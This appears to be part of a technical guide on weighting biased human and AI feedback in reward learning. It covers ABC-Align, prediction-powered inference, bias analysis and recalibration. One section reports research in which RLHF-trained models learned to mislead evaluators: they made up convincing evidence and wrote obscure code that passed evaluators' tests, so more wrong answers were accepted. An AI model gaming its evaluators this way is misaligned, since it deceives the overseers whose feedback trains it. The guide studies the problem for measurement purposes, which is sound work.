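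$$\hat g = a\,g_{\text{human}} + b\,g_{\text{AI}} + (1 - a - b)\,g_{\text{both}}.$$

Here $g_{\text{human}}$ comes from $n$ examples with human labels, $g_{\text{AI}}$ from $N$ examples that only the AI has labelled, and $g_{\text{both}}$ from the $n$ human-labelled examples, using the AI's labels instead. $b$ is a weight, not a bias.

The bias of the combination is $(1-a)$ times the bias of the AI labels, whatever $b$ is. Setting $a = 1$ removes the bias and gives prediction-powered inference, with $b$ in the role of $\lambda$. Setting $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ ignores the human labels completely. When there are far more AI labels than human ones, the best choice is

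$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}, \qquad b^* = (1 - a^*) + a^*\,\frac{C}{\sigma_f^2},$$

where $B$ is the size of the AI labels' systematic error in the gradient and $n$ is the number of human-labelled examples in the batch. $S$ has the same meaning as before, applied to gradients: it is the part of the variance under human labels that the AI labels cannot predict. The mean squared error is then $a^* S/n$, which is below the floor whenever $S$ is above zero.

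This has the same form as the experts' weight at the start of the section, $b^2/(b^2 + v_e)$, which assumed unlimited ratings, but the reduced variance $S/n$ replaces $v_e$. In the example with 100 expert scores, $S/n$ was 0.0083. If the ratings have a bias of 0.3, $a^*$ is 0.92 and the error falls by only 8 per cent. If the bias is 0.1, $a^*$ is 0.55 and the error falls by 45 per cent. Accepting bias therefore helps mainly when the bias is no larger than about the noise in the trusted estimate.

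Frankel and colleagues do not assume that $B$ is known. For reward models and DPO, their method adjusts $a$ and $b$ during training, using differences between two halves of each human-labelled batch. They prove that its average error approaches that of the best fixed values of $a$ and $b$. The proof assumes fresh human labels at every step, but their simulation reused the same 50 labelled pairs for 2,000 steps. If those pairs happen to be unrepresentative, they skew every step in the same direction, and adjusting $a$ and $b$ cannot reveal the error.

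The main experiments trained reward models on up to 10 per cent human labels and simulated the AI labels by reversing human verdicts at random. With 1 per cent human labels and a fifth of the AI labels reversed, the model trained with ABC-Align picked the preferred answer in 77 per cent of new pairs. The figure was 70 per cent with PP-SSL, an unbiased method based on prediction-powered inference, and 64 per cent with human labels alone. In DPO with 5 per cent human labels, the three scores were 72, 69 and 64 per cent, in the same order. Another experiment used school mathematics, where a program checked the answers to some problems and a reward model scored the rest. With 5 per cent of problems checked, the model trained with ABC-Align solved 72 per cent of new problems, 1.5 to 2 points more than with PP-SSL.

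These results mostly concern noise, because random reversals have no preferred direction. A further test used real reward models as the AI source. These models' disagreements with people were concentrated on features such as length and formatting. Human labels made up 5 per cent of the total.

| AI source's agreement with people | Human labels only | Mixed without correction | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
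|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (untrained model) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align is ahead in every row, including the last, where the labels come from an untrained model and carry no information about people's preferences. According to the theory, the method should then fall back on the human labels and score 66 per cent, so some other effect must have added 5 points. The meaningless labels may have kept the reward model from fitting its few human labels too closely. ABC-Align also did better with the source that agreed 74 per cent of the time than with the one that agreed 82 per cent, which suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance.

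In another test by Frankel and colleagues, with 5 per cent human labels and a tenth of the simulated labels reversed, ABC-Align scored about 68 per cent and PP-SSL about 64. When they tried a range of fixed weights instead of letting each method adjust its own, the best results were about 69 per cent for ABC-Align and 67 for PP-SSL. About half of ABC-Align's 4-point advantage therefore arose because PP-SSL's weight was badly set, not because its estimates were unbiased.

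### Should a developer insist on an unbiased estimate?

One reason to accept some bias is that requiring an unbiased estimate limits how much AI labels can help. Frankel and colleagues cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited AI labels. Another reason is that an unbiased estimate is only guaranteed to be right on average over many hypothetical projects, while a developer has only one set of 25 expert judgements. An unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.2 can easily be further from the truth than one with a bias of 0.1.

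An unbiased method, however, keeps its guarantee even when nobody knows how large the bias is, whereas the formula for $a^*$ requires that number. The table for the 1,000 ratings shows how much of the theoretical gain can disappear when the developer has to estimate the bias. An unbiased estimate also comes with valid confidence intervals, which a developer needs to decide whether a new policy is better than the old one.

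Minimising the total squared error can also concentrate error in the feature that the policy is most likely to exploit. Noise differs between training runs, but a bias toward length pushes every run the same way, and optimisation amplifies it. Suppose a reward depends on 20 features, each estimated from human labels with a variance of 0.01, and the cheap labels have a bias of 0.3 only on length. The total variance is 0.2, so the best single weight on the human labels is $a^* = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.2) = 0.31$. The total error falls from 0.2 to 0.062, but the estimate for length keeps a bias of 0.21, and its squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.044.

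One answer is to set the weight separately for the features in the error profile. For length alone, the formula gives $a^* = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9$, which leaves a bias of 0.03, and the cheap labels can be used for the other 19 features. This follows from the same arithmetic, but none of these studies tested it. Frankel and colleagues instead propose a version of their method that tracks the bias during training and gradually subtracts it, which requires storing one extra copy of the gradient.

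An unbiased estimate seems more important for comparing two policies, because the result is a single number and the wrong sign makes the worse policy look better. Some bias is probably worth accepting when training on very few human labels, if it affects features that a policy cannot easily exploit.

### When both sources are human and flawed

These methods treat AI labels as the biased source and human labels as the truth. When they are applied to ordinary raters and experts instead, "unbiased" means only that the result agrees with the experts on average. The correction moves a policy toward the tastes of whoever supplied the trusted labels. In the debiased DPO experiments on summaries and dialogue, for example, the "human" verdicts came from another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

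*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calculates the effect of systematic errors in yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose 90 per cent of a model's answers are correct, and experts accept 95 per cent of the correct answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. The model's estimated accuracy then approaches 86.5 per cent as the experts check more answers. If the experts' error rates are known, the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the 90 per cent.

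The best weights change too. Suppose there are 400 expert judgements instead of 25. If the experts have no bias, their best weight is 97 per cent. If they have a typical bias of 0.2 that is unrelated to the ratings' bias of 0.3, the best weight is only 68 per cent:

$$w = \frac{0.09 + 0.001}{(0.09 + 0.001) + (0.04 + 0.0025)} = 0.68$$

If the reference is flawed, ordinary ratings stay useful even when expert judgements are plentiful, because the two biases partly cancel. But if the biases have a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives the ratings a negative weight. In practice, the developer should then drop the ratings and give the experts 100 per cent of the weight. The choice between giving the experts 68 and 100 per cent depends on how much bias the two groups share, which cannot be worked out from the difference between their scores.

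Some recent methods allow for errors in the trusted labels. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) uses several imperfect human labels for each item instead of assuming that human labels are perfect, and focuses on coders' random mistakes. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* also relies on several imperfect measurements, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the same problem. With several imperfect measurements, the analyst must again ask which errors they share.

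Human ratings also cost money, which limits how many are worth buying. An AI judge can label another 10,000 answers for very little, so Frankel and colleagues can reasonably treat $N$ as almost unlimited. In the opening example, 100 ratings with a bias of 0.3 are worth 10 expert judgements and 1,000 are worth 11, so the last 900 ratings add the equivalent of one expert judgement. The developer must also pay raters to score the answers that the experts judged, because every method that subtracts a measured error needs both labels on the same answers.

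## Test the weights and renew them as the model changes

The weights depend on assumptions about how large the remaining biases are and how many of them the channels share. A developer can test these assumptions first on existing feedback, which takes little effort, and then with new expert judgements. The tests need repeating because the errors change as the policy learns.

### Predict one channel from the others

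The easiest test is to train the reward learner without one channel and see how well the learned reward predicts that channel's feedback. Because the feedback is noisy, a fair standard is how well one rater's scores predict another's. If a reward learned from comparisons and demonstrations barely predicts the ratings, at least one channel is very poor or the channels measure different things.

Good predictions are harder to interpret. In an earlier example, comparisons had an accuracy of 0.8, demonstrations had an accuracy of 0.5, and a preference for length affected both comparisons and ratings. Suppose the developer holds out the ratings and weights comparisons and demonstrations to predict them as well as possible.

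| Aim of the weights | Comparisons | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the true reward | 77% | 23% |
| Predict held-out ratings, if all errors are independent | 77% | 23% |
| Predict held-out ratings, given the shared bias | 92% | 8% |

The test would give the developer exactly the right weights if the errors were independent, but the shared bias makes it favour the channel that has the same bias as the ratings.

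In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) needed an automatic reward that imitated how people evaluate computer programs. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was set to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests available and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. Correctness, judged by passing every available test, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the same verdicts. A developer who chose between the two measures by their agreement with held-out human verdicts would therefore have chosen the two-test reward over correctness.

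Poor predictions can also mislead if the held-out channel is itself wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions that language models made with and without a user's feedback. On answers with planted flaws, revisions made without feedback fixed the flaw less often, but AI judges consistently preferred them when a large model wrote them. A developer testing the feedback against the judges' verdicts would have wrongly concluded that it was worthless.

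The best channel to hold out is therefore the one whose errors have the most different causes from the others'. Splitting the prediction errors by answer length, or by any other feature in the error profile, can show where the channels disagree. If a reward learned from ratings and comparisons increasingly overpredicts a demonstration-based score as answers get longer, the channels disagree about length, and only a reference can show which is right.

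### Vary the assumed biases

Epidemiologists often have to report a result without knowing how large a bias is. In a quantitative bias analysis, they recalculate the result under a range of plausible biases. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions. In a simple analysis, researchers assume one value for each unknown bias, and in a multidimensional analysis they try many combinations of values. In a tipping-point analysis, they look for the values that would overturn the conclusion. In a probabilistic analysis, they draw the values at random from a distribution and report the spread of the results.

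Suppose the average ratings of three policies are 7.0 for A, 7.3 for B and 7.5 for C. B's answers are 0.5 standard deviations longer than A's, and C's are 1.5 standard deviations longer than A's. The developer suspects that raters add $\gamma$ points for each standard deviation of length, beyond any real benefit of length. The corrected scores are $7.3 - 0.5\gamma$ for B and $7.5 - 1.5\gamma$ for C.

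| Assumed $\gamma$ | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 7.30 | 7.50 | C |
| 0.1 | 7.00 | 7.25 | 7.35 | C |
| 0.2 | 7.00 | 7.20 | 7.20 | B and C tie |
| 0.3 | 7.00 | 7.15 | 7.05 | B |
| 0.4 | 7.00 | 7.10 | 6.90 | B |

B beats A throughout the table, and would until $\gamma$ reached 0.6. The choice between B and C changes at $\gamma = 0.2$, so more evidence on whether $\gamma$ is above or below 0.2 would be useful.

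A second bias can weaken a conclusion that looked safe. If raters also give the new policies, B and C, an extra 0.15 points for fluent style, B's lead over A disappears at $\gamma = 0.3$. The comparison between B and C stays the same because both get the bonus.

For the probabilistic version, suppose an experiment with padded answers gives an estimate of 0.15 for $\gamma$, with a standard error of 0.08. C is better than B in 73 per cent of random draws of $\gamma$. If the measured lead of C over B also has a standard error of 0.05, the figure falls to 70 per cent. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* describes a similar procedure for yes-or-no labels. The analyst uses a validation sample to estimate how the true label depends on the recorded one, draws new coefficients within their margin of error, simulates the missing true labels, and repeats the process many times.

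The result depends on which kinds of error the analyst allows for. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* ran one analysis that assumed the same error rates for everyone and two that let the rates differ. A developer should likewise let annotators' error rates differ between policies. The diet study used 24-hour recalls as its reference, so it could still miss errors that recalls share with other self-reports.

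When several biases act one after another, Gerlach-Wood and colleagues recommend correcting them in reverse order. For written critiques, this means correcting the coder's mistakes before the critic's. The developer should also recalculate the weights for each set of assumptions, since the best weights depend on how the biases are correlated.

The values to try can come from validation studies, earlier research, expert opinion or logical limits, but not from the main data alone. The *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables* (Shaw, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) also gives advice for cases where researchers know little or nothing about the size of the error. Epidemiologists themselves seldom follow such advice. In a review that Gerlach-Wood and colleagues cite, 44 per cent of 565 medical studies mentioned measurement error, and only 7 per cent of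 those investigated or corrected it.

### Compare policies on fresh reference measurements

The final test is to train a policy with each plausible set of weights and have experts judge the results. Checking only how often each reward model agrees with stored comparisons takes less work, but *RewardBench 2* (2025) shows that it is unreliable. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. When the reward model and the policy started from different base models, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy.

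One reason is that mistakes of the same size can have very different effects on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers. In the simplest case, training changes an answer's log-score at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - V\big],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, and $V$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy gives a bad answer worth 0 in 60 per cent of cases, a mediocre one worth 0.5 in 39 per cent, and an excellent one worth 1 in 1 per cent. The average reward is 0.205. The mediocre answer's log-score initially grows about 14 times as fast as the excellent one's, only because the policy gives it more often. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer as 0, only the excellent answer gains. Shang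 and colleagues prove that such a mistake can speed up learning, because a policy may otherwise get stuck on mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time.

Mistakes about very unlikely answers barely matter at first. But the proof of this holds only if the answers' initial probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Shang and colleagues also designed accuracy measures that give harmful mistakes more weight. These usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

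In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026), an AI evaluator used in training wrongly marked all eight attempts at one task as successes. This did not affect training, which used only the differences between attempts. In another task, a single wrong label shifted the training signals by 0.82 on average. Directing checks at labels that would change the signal left 77 wrong labels after 120 updates, compared with 141 after random checks. Checks chosen this way are good for cleaning up training data, but to estimate a channel's average bias, a developer still needs to know how likely each label was to be chosen for checking.

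Even a high correlation between proxy scores and real outcomes does little to guarantee a good choice of policy. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) calculated the worst loss that a given correlation allows when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of $K$ policies for each task. The correlation $r$ guarantees something only if $1 - r^2$ is below about $2.92/K$. At $r = 0.9$, it guarantees nothing once there are 15 policies. With five policies, keeping the loss within five percentage points on every possible set of outcomes requires a correlation of about 0.9995. These are worst cases, and Viola shows that the expected loss is much smaller when the errors are small and random, but that reassurance does not extend to systematic errors.

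An evaluator that ranks policies correctly on each task can still pick the wrong one to use for all tasks. Suppose policy A succeeds 90 per cent of the time on one task and 40 per cent on another, while B succeeds 50 per cent of the time on both. An evaluator scores A at 60 and 10 and B at 50 and 50. Both rankings are correct, but the evaluator's averages put B ahead by 15 points when A is really ahead by 15. Viola therefore recommends publishing the real and estimated averages for every policy.

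The reference measurements have to be fresh because selecting the best result introduces a bias. If ten equally good policies are each scored by averaging 100 independent expert judgements, and each average has a standard error of 0.1, the highest average will be about 0.15 too high. A developer who used those judgements to choose the weights needs new judgements to measure how good the winning policy is.

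### How wrong can the model of a person be?

Tests like these cover a limited number of tasks. Theorists have asked more generally whether a learner whose model of human behaviour is slightly wrong will infer a reward that is also only slightly wrong. Most of their work concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations.

Hong and Bhatia's proof that a tiny bias can cause a large error uses actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of demonstrations, they construct a person who, under certain rewards, is abnormally likely to choose exactly the recorded actions. This abnormality is confined to a very narrow range around each action, so the person's overall behaviour hardly changes. But the learner sees only those actions, and infers a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible.

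Such a person is very contrived. The proportional limit on the error that Hong and Bhatia also proved applies to models in which the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$:

$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. The right side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ differs from the model's prediction $\tilde\pi$. If $c = 0.5$ and the divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.08, and halving the divergence halves this limit.

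The limit can still be too loose to be useful. Suppose a person values a reward one step later at 80 per cent of an immediate one, the learner assumes 90 per cent, and there are four possible actions with rewards of at most 1. Hong and Bhatia's formula for short-sightedness then guarantees only that the divergence is at most 40.

Hong and Bhatia's experiments were more encouraging. They collected attempts at a simulated moon landing from ten people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed. As they moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards the human behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. However, the only unknown in the reward was the position of the landing pad, and a reward for chatbot answers can go wrong in many more ways.

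*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies exactly which errors in a model are tolerable. With unlimited data, a mistaken model is harmless if the person behaves exactly as it predicts for another reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. A wrong $\beta$ meets this condition because it only multiplies the reward by a constant.

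This can be reconciled with the experiments of Ghosal and colleagues, in which overestimating $\beta$ did so much damage. Those learners had only a few pieces of feedback, so one mistake could outweigh several good choices. The value of $\beta$ also still matters when a learner combines channels, because they have to share one scale.

The later analysis, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), is more pessimistic. It defines the distance between two rewards as 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, guarantees that a small change in behaviour will change the inferred reward by only a small distance. For example, at $\beta = 1$, somebody who prefers the first of two answers by 0.01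 picks it 50.25 per cent of the time, and somebody who prefers the second by 0.01 picks the first 49.75 per cent of the time. Their choice rates differ by half a percentage point, but the distance between their rewards is 1.

They also prove that any error in the assumed discount factor, which is how much a reward one step later is worth now, can produce a distance of at least 0.5. Suppose entering a room earns 950 points and leaving it one step later costs 1,000. For a person with a discount factor of 0.95, the two cancel, so their behaviour doesn't reveal either amount. At 0.96, the same visit loses 10 points, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about. A similar result holds for errors about what an action will lead to.

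The two groups' results are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask whether a model is safe for every possible reward, including rewards with enormous parts that cancel, while Hong and Bhatia exclude some of the awkward cases and average over datasets. The groups also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be close by Hong and Bhatia's measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. But their own measure treats the reversal of a 0.01 preference as the worst possible error, although acting on it would leave the person almost no worse off. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of the negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed.

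A close fit to behaviour gives developers no guarantee, but serious failure is not inevitable. The results on discounting apply mainly to demonstrations of long tasks, because a single judgement of a finished answer involves no sequence of steps.

Recent theory mostly adds conditions under which inference works. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a reward learned from a slightly mistaken expert carries over to new environments about as well as the expert's own mistaken reward would. But the proof assumes that a reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour, and Skalse and Abate had already shown that very nearly this kind of error is tolerable. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns from examples in which the reward is known instead of assuming a model of behaviour. The developer therefore needs such examples,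 much as other corrections need a validation sample.

A preference for length also fits Skalse and Abate's description, since a judge who favors long answers behaves like an unbiased judge whose reward includes a bonus for length. This altered reward ranks policies almost correctly when their answers are about the same length, but badly once one policy has learned to write much longer answers.

### Why calibration expires

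Training changes which answers annotators see, favouring those they overrate. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 across a policy's answers, and annotators make consistent errors with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.5. If a developer picks the highest-rated of 100 answers, its quality will on average be 2.05 above the policy's mean, and it will be overrated by 1.02. The annotators judge exactly as before, but a validation sample from the selected answers would show an average bias of about 1, while one from the original answers would show none. In the terms used earlier, the error has become differential between the old policy and the new.

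The answers may also become harder to judge. Wen and colleagues tested this with 35 people who checked answers to questions about long passages and 10 students who checked programs. The checkers had 3 minutes per answer or 10 minutes per program, and did not know whether the model had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | All verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
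|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward made for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the model failing different questions. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, and the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on real correctness instead, people accepted far fewer of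 their wrong answers.

This is strong evidence that human error rates can change during training, but the size of the change may differ in other settings because the models were small and are now old, there were only two types of task, and the evaluators worked under time limits. Stronger models may be right more often as well as more persuasive.

An outdated correction can be worse than none. Suppose 40 per cent of programs are correct both before and after training, and evaluators accept 70 per cent of the correct ones. Using the acceptance rates for wrong programs in the table, approval rises from 46 to 57 per cent. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates gives

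$$\theta = \frac{0.567 - 0.296}{0.70 - 0.296} = 67\%.$$

Approval rises by 11 points, but correcting it with the old rate makes the share of correct programs appear to rise by 27 points, although nothing has improved. Using the new rate of 47.9 per cent gives the right share, 40 per cent.

The people who give feedback change too. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer a reward from someone still learning the task, and points out that earlier methods for learning from imperfect people assumed their behaviour stayed fixed. A demonstrator's mistakes in the first week are a poor guide to their mistakes a year later.

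### An old bias profile on new material

Calibration can remain useful after the material changes. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, November 2026) tests this with a method that compares an AI judge's labels with human ones, summarises the judge's bias in a few sentences, and asks the judge to grade again with that summary in its instructions. The judge, GPT-5-mini, marked individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems as sound or unsound. It was too strict, particularly towards the end of a solution.

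Murugaboopathy and colleagues tested an outdated profile by measuring a judge's bias on 636 early solution steps and using the result to regrade 1,000 late ones. Without a profile, the share of late steps the judge marked as sound was 18.4 percentage points too low. The early-step profile reduced this gap to 8.8 points, almost as much as a profile based on steps from every part of the solutions, which reduced it to 8.5. In another test, a profile built from half of the problems reduced the gap on unseen problems from 6.0 points to 0.2.

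The judge was too strict on late steps even without the profile, so a general instruction to be more lenient would have helped. Telling the judge only its overall bias worked about as well as giving it a detailed profile. The summary mostly moved the judge's threshold. On a test set with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1 to 58.3 per cent. Moving the threshold cannot fix the problem in Wen and colleagues' experiments, where people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

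No model in the LUCID test was trained to win the judge's approval either. The late steps differ from the early ones, so the test supports reusing a profile on somewhat different material from the same source, but it provides little evidence about a policy that has been optimised against the feedback. The judge was also an AI that can follow written instructions about its bias, and the same instructions may not work on people.

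The method's safeguards seem easier to transfer. It regrades only if the measured bias exceeds both two standard errors and 2 percentage points, and it keeps the new grades only if they reduce the gap on a fresh batch of 100 to 500 expert-labelled items. On one balanced dataset, the first rule prevented regrading that would have increased the gap from 0.4 to 38.6 points. Neither rule can detect bias in the expert labels.

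### When to draw a new validation sample

A developer should draw new validation answers before using feedback to decide whether a newly trained policy is better than the old one. Training makes the errors differ between the two policies, so an old sample is least reliable at this point. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a move towards retraining reward models repeatedly. Each retraining is a good time to draw another small sample.

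Murugaboopathy and colleagues recommend measuring the bias again after a change of subject or judge, and checking the calibration when models or prompts change. For human feedback, new annotators, new instructions or a different time limit are equally good reasons. Some warning signs are cheap to monitor between samples:

- answers become longer, or differ in some other way from those the experts judged;
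- approval rises while complaints or failed tests do not fall;
- one channel starts to disagree with the others more than before.

None of these proves that the calibration has failed, and a bias can grow without any of them, so they should supplement a regular schedule.

The size of the new sample depends on how large a change the test needs to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 48 per cent in the share of wrong answers accepted, the test needs about 110 wrong answers from each policy. Experts have to check about 180 answers to find that many if 60 per cent are wrong, and about 1,100 if 10 per cent are wrong. A policy that makes fewer mistakes therefore needs a larger sample or a risk score that finds likely mistakes.

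The old sample does not have to go to waste. It is now a possibly biased source, and the formula for combining biased and unbiased estimates applies to it. Suppose 400 old validation answers give a standard error of 0.05, and the bias typically shifts by 0.2 between policies. If 100 new answers give a standard error of 0.1, their best weight is

$$\frac{0.05^2 + 0.2^2}{0.05^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.81.$$

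After several rounds, the developer will have records of how far the bias moves and can replace the assumed 0.2 with a measured value.
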